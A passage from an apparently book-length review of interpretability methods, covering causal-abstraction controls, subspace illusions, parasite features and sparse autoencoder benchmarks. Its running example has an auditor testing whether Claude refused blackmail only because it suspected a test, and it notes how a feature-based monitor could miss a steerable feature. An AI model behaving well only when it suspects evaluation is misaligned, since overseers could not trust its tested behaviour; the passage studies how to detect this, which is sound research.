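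The most practical of these checks is to compare the network with random ones. Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features from random networks, and Sutter and colleagues note that earlier, linear searches for causal abstractions sometimes beat chance on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test, in which the researcher repeats the entire analysis, including the search for a map, on many randomised versions of the network. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

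The choice of random network determines what the test rules out. Randomising every parameter checks whether the score depends on training at all. Randomising only one part checks whether that part matters, and a partly trained version can show when the mechanism appeared. On the Pythia task, the eight-layer map would fail the first test, because it does about as well on random models as on trained ones, while the linear map would probably pass.

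A higher score on trained networks than on random ones doesn't show that the algorithm is right. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, non-linear maps often scored above 80% on random networks but close to 100% on trained ones, with both the right algorithm and the wrong one. A more demanding control is to train a network to use a rival algorithm and check that the original one fails the test on that network. This is feasible for a small network but much harder for a language model's decision about whether to blackmail someone, because nobody has a precise algorithm for that decision to train into a network.

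### Many explanations of one small network

Even strict limits on the map may leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of explanations. They assigned variables only to actual neurons, without using rotations or other flexible functions.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then for logic gates ("and", "or" and so on) that were consistent with each neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that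 matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had a perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

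The largest of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because many of the interpretations hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In the first one listed, one neuron represents "the inputs are not both 1" and another represents "both inputs are 0". If the second statement is true, so is the first. A later neuron therefore has the same value on every input whether it computes "first or second" or just copies the first, but these count as separate interpretations.

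If two interpretations count as one when they assign every neuron the same value on each of the four possible inputs, the 24 reduce to six. In some of the six, a certain neuron in the second layer represents "the inputs match", and in others it represents "both inputs are 1". The neuron has three levels of activation, so a researcher can draw the line between 0 and 1 in either of two places.

Interchange interventions narrow the choice considerably. In this second network, only 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR could be aligned perfectly. That still leaves more than one explanation, but far fewer than the 114,230 interpretations that the circuit method produced for the same network.

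One reason for the surplus is that networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and recommends more targeted interventions to separate the pathways. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation in their experiments by choosing the simplest, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

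It is unknown whether large language models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model does far more tasks than a network that only computes XOR, which may leave less room for alternative explanations, but it also has many more neurons in which to find them.

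### When several explanations are good enough

Having several explanations that pass the tests isn't a problem if they all give the same answer to the question someone is asking. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

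Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same mechanism without having to identify it. They make variants of each model by changing only components that don't matter for the behaviour. They then check whether the two models' activations resemble each other about as closely as each model's activations resemble those of its own variants.

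On indirect object identification, the average similarity score was 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. An explanation of a small Pythia model might therefore also apply to a large one. However, the method measures similarity with linear transformations, so it too depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

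Explanations that pass a test can still differ in ways that matter. P and Q give the same sum for every input, so either can predict sums, but running the network would work just as well. Someone who wanted to edit the network, for instance to make it treat a + b as zero, would need to know which of the two it implements.

The auditor in the blackmail test also needs to choose between "Claude suspected a test" and "Claude would refuse to blackmail anyone", because they lead to different predictions about what Claude would do to a real engineer. But if the auditor had ten explanations that differed on which layer represents the suspicion, and all ten predicted that the model would still refuse without the suspicion, the difference would be harmless.

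That seems a better standard than uniqueness, but it is hard to meet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence, but nobody can list that set for a large model. An auditor could instead search for a rival explanation that passes the same tests and gives the opposite answer about the real engineer. Finding one would show that the tests were inadequate and suggest which intervention to try next. If the auditor found none, that would be reassuring only if the search had been thorough.

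## Interventions that get the predicted output by the wrong route

DAS limits the alignment map to a rotation, which removes much of the freedom that lets an unrestricted map fit any algorithm. But swapping activations along a single direction can still produce the answer that a false explanation predicts, by sending information to the output along a route the network doesn't normally use.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

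Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has only three hidden neurons. On an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃

so the network copies its input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The neuron h₁ also holds x, but it is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is zero. The neuron h₂ is dormant: it is always 0, although any other value would change the output.

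Suppose a researcher runs the network on the base 1 and swaps in parts of its state from the source 5.

| What the researcher swaps | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Source and base differ by 4/√2 along it, entirely because of h₁. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), so the swap adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, even though h₂ is the same in source and base. Because h₂ has a weight of 2, the output rises by 4.

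This happens for any base and source, so the claim "this direction holds the input" has perfect IIA. But the direction doesn't include the only neuron that carries the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Language models can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only a 768-dimensional vector to the residual stream. The null space of the MLP's output weights therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the neurons' activations along those dimensions has no effect on anything later in the model.

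Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in indirect object identification, where the model must choose the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal.

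Their main score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's logit. A score above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, as the explanation predicts.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
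| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(The residual stream has no true null space, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore.)

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation removes the effect, just as swapping both h₁ and h₂ does in the small network. This makes the direction DAS found there suspicious. In the residual stream, all three swaps work, so the direction DAS found there is believable.

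Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP takes part.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not after they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This helps explain why editing a fact with a small change to one layer's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant direction.

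### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same test would reject good explanations. In the small network, everyone accepts the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), as faithful. But part of it lies in the null space, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

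That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Treated the same way, the illusory direction gives 2.6, slightly better than the faithful one. If both vectors are first rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary swap along a line, both give exactly 5. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this network, because the output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. There is more output to compare in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

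Wu and colleagues argue more generally that there is no reason to expect a network's representations to be orthogonal to the null space of later weights. A faithful direction will usually have a component in that null space, so the presence of one is, on its own, poor evidence of an illusion.

They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, but the suspicious direction in the MLP changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. They would treat such a low score as a failure to find anything. They point out that a preference can shrink by half without changing behaviour, for instance when the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

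That example is less worrying for these sentences, where the model typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction in the logit difference lowers this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues say that a few components with effects of that size could together reverse the answer.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction is evidence only for the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer", and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

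What remains in dispute is how to describe an MLP that has no effect as a whole but contains a direction that does. Perhaps it represents the names' order twice, with opposite effects that cancel, and the swap changes only one copy. Wu and colleagues would regard that as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule it out for any particular MLP, but find it implausible that every MLP along the route would contain such a balanced pair. (The two sides overlap: Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

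The result with random weights seems to support the view of Makelov and colleagues. If a direction appears regardless of what the MLP has learned, we can infer very little about that learning from finding it.

### States the network never produces

Swapping along the illusory direction puts the small network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces because h₂ is always 0 on a normal run. An interchange intervention can therefore combine activations from two normal runs into a state that never occurs in any normal run.

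Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use geometry to explain why combining parts of two natural network states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that for any convex region other than a box aligned with the axes, some swap of coordinates between two points in the region gives a point outside it.

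Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models, using three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. They compared the altered activations with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They don't conclude that the earlier findings were wrong, because an unnatural state can be harmless.

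In the three-neuron network, the correct intervention, swapping h₃, also produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5). This state differs from the natural state for 5, (5, 0, 5), only in h₁, which is disconnected and has no effect on the output. The illusory state (3, 2, 1) also gives the same output as (5, 0, 5), but the network computes it as 2×2 + 1×1 instead of 1×5. Grant and colleagues note that such a difference doesn't matter for a claim about the layer's total output but can undermine a claim about how each neuron contributes to it.

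Another of their examples shows the harm more clearly. Three ReLU neurons take a state with four entries as input, and the network assigns the state to class A if the neurons' total output is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. A researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference to each B state, hoping to turn it into an A state.

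| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in case 1 it does so only through neuron 3, which is never active on a natural state. The researcher would see the predicted answer and learn nothing about how the network recognises an A.

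To confirm the diagnosis, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, after which the network no longer answers A. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same move also removes the effect in case 2, where neuron 3 was never involved. The effect disappears there because the point halfway between the two A states has a total of zero and so doesn't count as an A.

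An unnatural state can also change behaviour in situations that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, to the example, along with a number that represents the context. With natural states, the network answers C only if the context number is above 1.25. After the intervention in case 1, it answers C if the number is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would find that the intervention worked perfectly and would miss this side effect.

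### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To remedy this, Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural states while searching for the direction. In the network that adds a, b and c, for example, the swap might be meant to change a + b to 9 and leave c at 3. Some ordinary inputs, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3), already have those values. The method averages the network's activations on such inputs and adds a penalty for the distance between this average and the swapped activation.

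The researchers tested the penalty on the experiment in which Alpaca judged whether a price fell within a range. A small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On artificial data with ten classes, they trained one search for directions only on the network's answers and another only on a version of the penalty. IIA was above 99% for both, but the earth mover's distance between swapped and natural activations was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

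This is a useful improvement, but Grant and colleagues call it an initial step. The penalty reduces harmless and harmful differences alike, and unusual neurons can still become active even when the distance is smaller. The average used as a target can also be unnatural, like the halfway point between the two A states. The proposed algorithm determines which inputs are averaged, so if it is wrong, the search uses the wrong targets.

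### Parasite features

The routes described so far depend on a direction that is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that false explanations can also pass by combining two directions that the network normally uses.

In one thought experiment, a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. A direction in one of its layers controls this choice. An engineer adds a neuron to that layer whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's behavior.

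The state can be written as (gender neuron, verb direction), where a positive second number leads to "is" and a negative one to "are". "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, 0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, 0.5). The direction (1, −1)/√2 lies at 45 degrees to both axes. Replacing the component along this direction in the man sentence's state with the one from the woman sentence adds (1, −1) and gives (0, −0.5), so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap makes it seem that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

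What Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature combines a discriminating direction, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model itself doesn't connect the two. Subspace illusions are a special case. In general, the model may use the discriminating direction for another purpose, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The intervention may then produce a state that the model reaches naturally on other inputs, which makes the parasite feature harder to detect by measuring how far that state is from natural ones.

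Sutter and colleagues trained a linear map on Pythia-1B and, without using an artificial neuron, found a swap that made gender control verb number. In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation did about as well as the more flexible map. At its best layer, the rotation made the intended verb form about 12 times as likely relative to the other form.

Nobody would believe this explanation, because the unaltered model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A parasite is more likely to mislead people when the false algorithm also predicts the model's normal answers.

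### Three conditions

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite under three conditions:

1. A steering direction exists. Beyond a threshold on one side, the model gives one answer, and beyond a threshold on the other side it gives the other.
2. A discriminating direction exists, which cleanly separates inputs with the property from inputs without it.
3. The two groups are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, for a single strength of swap to work on every pair. The two directions also can't be parallel.

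The third condition is easiest to see when the directions are at right angles. The map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction, multiplies it by a number λ, and moves the base by that amount along the steering direction. The move must be long enough to change the answer when source and base belong to different groups, but too short to change it when they belong to the same group.

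Suppose the groups are at least 1.8 apart, and members of the same group differ by at most 0.2. Every activation is at +1 or −1 along the steering direction, and the thresholds are at +0.5 and −0.5. A swap between groups must move the activation by more than 1.5 to change the answer, so λ must be above 1.5/1.8 ≈ 0.83. A swap within a group must move it by less than 0.5 to keep the answer the same, so λ must be below 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Any λ between 0.83 and 2.5 therefore gives a perfect score.

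λ can't vary freely in a rotation, because a rotation has to measure and move along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, which require the groups to be much further apart relative to the distance to the threshold. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes parasites rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### Carrying the one

The most important case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. A published benchmark for interpretability methods proposes that the model uses the method taught in school, which is to add the last digits, add the first digits, and carry a one if the last digits add up to 10 or more. The intermediate variable of interest is whether there is a carry.

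The base input 27 + 64 has a carry and the source input 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the carry variable should lower the tens digit of 91 by one and give 81.

Plain rotations can't make this work reliably in Llama. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear map on only two coordinates, then swapped one of the resulting coordinates. At layer 20, this produced the predicted answer in nearly all test cases. Since the algorithm is plausible and the sums were new, a researcher might reasonably have concluded that they had found Llama's carry variable.

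Sutter and colleagues then set activations to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Natural activations with a carry and without one formed two groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved activations along the other diagonal. So the plane contained information about carrying, and moving activations within it could change the sum by 10, but Llama did not appear to use the carry information to control that change.

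Next, they removed the plane from the activations, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Nearly half of all pairs of last digits require a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the plane held the model's only record of the carry. The model can therefore add without the plane, even though the plane can control its answer.

The evidence is strong but not conclusive. Removing random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points, so removing this plane did slightly more damage than removing a typical one. Sutter and colleagues also warn that later components sometimes take over the work of one that a researcher has removed. A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that Llama never used the plane or that it had a backup. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable, which Llama may store elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

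### Checks beyond the predicted answer

A successful swap shows that a state is sufficient to change the output in the predicted way. Removing the state tests whether it is necessary, but the result depends on what is removed. In the three-neuron network, removing only the illusory direction turns the state (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The output falls because setting the direction to zero, which is the same as swapping in its value from the input 0, activates the dormant neuron. Removing both h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at 1, so the direction is not actually necessary. Researchers should therefore remove the whole plane that contains the discriminating and steering directions, as Sutter and colleagues did. To look for a backup, they can also check whether later components become more active after the removal.

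The geometry of the subspace gives independent evidence. When Sutter and colleagues mapped a plane for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. Makelov and colleagues made a similar comparison for the order of the two names. They calculated the direction that most strongly affects the heads that copy the name. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS had found in the residual stream was 0.78, whereas two random directions there would typically score about 0.04.

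Makelov and colleagues sensibly recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where the illusion they describe is less likely. But this doesn't protect against parasites, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream.

Researchers should also report how far their interventions move activations from natural states, though a large distance isn't enough to reject an explanation. In the three-neuron network, the correct swap ends 2.8 away from the nearest natural state and the illusory one only 2.4 away. Researchers can learn more by checking whether the intervention activates neurons that are inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind, and by repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

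The most persuasive check may be to run the same search for an absurd effect. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, none of which has anything to do with carrying. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. They also made the topic of a review control how Llama judged its sentiment, so swapping "breakfast" for "concert" could shift that judgement even though the adjectives stayed the same. If the search can make a carry subtract 7, then its success in making a carry subtract 10 is very weak evidence that the model carries the one.

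An auditor could use the same control in the blackmail test. Suppose a swap along a direction labelled "this is a test" makes Claude more willing to blackmail the engineer. The direction might combine a signal that the prompt sounds artificial with a separate signal that drives refusals. The auditor could train the same kind of map to make "this is a test" determine something irrelevant, such as whether the reply is in French. If that worked equally well, the original swap would be little evidence of why Claude had declined.

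## Studies that apply both criteria to the same explanations

The constructed examples so far show that reconstruction and intervention tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation, but not how often this happens in practice. Several studies have scored the same features on both tests, or scored different kinds of features on the same causal test. Their results suggest that reconstruction is a weak guide to causal performance. A very poor reconstruction score is a bad sign, but once reconstruction is reasonably good, improving it further often doesn't improve control of the model, and sometimes control gets worse.

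### One task with known variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had shown that three attributes matter to the circuit for this task: the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

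They first built a dictionary from these attributes. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. Any activation is then approximately

â = average + v(answer) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

This supervised dictionary shows how well a short description can do, which gives the scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) something to be compared with.

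Makelov and colleagues' reconstruction test has two parts. First, they replace the activations of a group of attention heads with their reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. Second, they replace the activations with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the preference for the right name is stronger than with the average alone, the error contains something needed for the task.

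The control test changes one attribute. Turning Mary into Anna, for example, means removing one feature from the activation and adding another. The edit is accurate if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a real prompt about Anna.

Standard SAEs trained on prompts for this task did well on both halves of the reconstruction test but much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Two newer types, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary. These newer SAEs did best when the researchers chose the features that brought the activation nearest to its target, and less well when the researchers chose features by their apparent meaning. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did badly on both tests.

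A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well but give poor control over the model if each feature represents a combination of attributes. Makelov and colleagues imagine an SAE with about 100,000 features, one for every combination of the answer, the repeated name and the order of the two names. A single active feature would reconstruct each activation almost perfectly. But no feature would represent the answer alone, so changing the answer would mean replacing the whole reconstruction. The model would still give the expected answer after such an edit, so Makelov and colleagues also recorded how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

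Large features can also keep an SAE from finding small ones. One attention head uses both the answer and the repeated name to decide which earlier words to read from. Removing either changes the model's preference by a similar amount, but the answer vectors are slightly longer. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs found a feature for up to 85% of the answer names but for at most 10% of the repeated names. When the researchers shrank the answer vectors, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. The effect is a milder version of the one in the two-part activation, where training on squared error kept the large part and dropped the useful one.

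The results also depend on the task. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date with a later year, swapping two SAE features matched the effect of a real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no change. In a small model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs explained a good share of the variance, but swapping up to eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised features.

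### Features that match a concept and do nothing

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found a sharper disagreement in small models trained on artificial languages. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands, so the model must track how many expressions are still needed. With suitable settings, replacing the model's activations with TopK reconstructions left more than 99% of its output grammatical.

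Menon and colleagues studied an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. They fixed it at zero, its largest value and the negative of that value, expecting the model to stop too early or too late. In all four examples they report, the model still produced the right number of expressions (between one and eight). Changing a feature for adjectives in a simple English grammar had no visible effect either. The model must keep some record of the count, since its output is nearly always grammatical. The feature may therefore be one of several copies of that record or a by-product of the mechanism that does the counting. In either case, labeling the feature "controls when to stop" would be wrong.

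Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for inactive features in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into eight-dimensional activations and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs on these activations and matched each true feature to the dictionary direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. A match usually counts as a success if this similarity is at least 0.90.

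| | 4 active directions | 13 active directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0.0106 | 0.0003 |
| True features matched at 0.90 or above | 100% | 11% |
| Best matches that never fired when the feature was present | 2 of 22 (9%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |

The degraded SAE has 13 active directions, yet its reconstruction loss is about 34 times lower. The comparison is uneven because the toy model's inputs contain only 1.6 active features on average, and 13 directions are more than enough to copy an activation with eight entries. This shows why a reconstruction score is hard to interpret without knowing the sparsity.

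Bal's abstract describes the 77% as features that had passed the 0.90 standard, which does not fit with an SAE in which only about 11% of features passed. The detailed results list just one of the 17 that did. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the software, 18 of 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those (17%) never fired. The figure for the well-trained SAE was again 2 of 22. The 77% therefore describes one training run and should not be read as a typical failure rate.

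The inactive matches in the second run occur because the toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learns a single direction for each such line. The SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so that direction fires for only one of the two features. The matching ignores signs, so it counts both features as found, one of them with a similarity of 0.9997. Comparing signs would have exposed every inactive match in that run.

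These features also show that removing a direction and steering along it can give different results. Removing the direction had no effect on the second feature, because the direction was never active. But pushing the activation backwards along it raised that feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A monitor based on this direction would therefore miss the feature, even though someone could use the direction to steer it.

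Researchers know the right answer in a toy setting, so they can show that a failure is possible and explain its cause, but they can't tell how common it is in a language model, where features are far more numerous and may be arranged differently. Bal ran a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser standard of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of the seven matches never fired.

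### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

RAVEL, a benchmark published in 2024, tests whether changing a model's features can change one fact it gives about a real entity without changing others. For example, a researcher copies some feature values from the activation for "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris", trying to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The overall score is the average of a cause score, which measures how often the intended attribute changes, and an isolation score, which measures how often the others stay the same. Leaving the activation unchanged would ideally score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, and replacing all of it would ideally score the reverse. Both average 0.5, so that is the natural baseline.

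*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on RAVEL and on measures of reconstruction, interpretability and other properties. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation on its own, did slightly worse than the others on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. They did best on RAVEL and several other tests of whether features separate concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient.

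Two of those other tests deserve little weight. They set features to zero and measure how this changes the accuracy of separately trained probes, without running the rest of the model, so they can't show what the model does with the features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that with 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. This is a more basic fault, because the scores, taken at face value, would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a fully trained one. Chanin, who also co-authored *SAEBench*, recommends abandoning both tests.

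RAVEL did better in this audit. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, the overall RAVEL score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The cause score varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Because the overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, the isolation score must have moved by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. The seed evidently affects the balance between cause and isolation in each intervention.

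Small differences between SAEs are much harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and applied 34 measures. Only seven showed differences between the variants that exceeded chance variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two used probes, and the last was the overall RAVEL score. On the cause score alone, a different variant scored best for each seed.

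A researcher who reports a small gain in reconstruction usually can't tell from these benchmarks whether causal performance also improved. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in Chanin's tests, but a steady measure can still favour the wrong features.

### Readable features and steering

Researchers often choose SAE features for steering because the features have clear descriptions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretability predicts usefulness for steering, using 90 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they amplified a feature while the model being steered wrote, and another model judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the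 instructions and remained fluent.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more active features per token.

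Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. Steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of a possible 2. An SAE's interpretability no longer correlated with its percentage improvement (−0.07). They take this as evidence that interpretability doesn't matter for the most effective features.

That claim goes further than the data, because a percentage improvement depends on the starting point. Suppose one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.25 and another from 0.20 to 0.40. The first improves by 150% and the second by 100%, but the second is better for steering both before and after selection. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still be better for steering after selection. The weak correlation of 0.298 is the more reliable result, and it is itself a good reason to test a feature before steering with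 it.

### Sparse autoencoder features against plain neurons

If SAEs find the units that a model computes with, their features should locate an algorithm's variables better than single neurons do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this with interchange interventions in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They chose an algorithm for each task and looked for features that could serve as one of its variables. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers and test sets.

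| Features swapped | Continent of a city (RAVEL) | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Carry in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Single neurons | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| The whole activation | 53 | 46 | 35 |

(Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.)

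SAE features were no better than neurons, and usually somewhat worse. Results for Gemma-2-2B were similar, except on the carry, where every method was close to chance. The averages include layers that may not hold the variable, which exaggerates some gaps. At the best layer for the continent, distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 83, neurons 80 and SAE features 72.

The benchmark doesn't report reconstruction scores, but some of them follow from the definitions. Neurons and the whole activation reconstruct the activation perfectly because they are the activation. A full set of directions produced by rotation, as in DAS, also loses nothing. So three methods with perfect reconstruction scored 75, 68 and 53 on the same task. Reconstruction can't account for those differences, because the scores depend on whether the description separates the continent from everything else about the city.

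RAVEL is a good test of that separation because half of its prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. The carry result is harder to interpret because Llama may not use a carry variable. Sutter and colleagues' map for the same algorithm passed nearly every test, although Llama did not seem to rely on what the map had found. A method that beat every score in the last column might therefore be finding a variable that Llama uses or imposing one that it doesn't use.

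### Whether the comparison is fair

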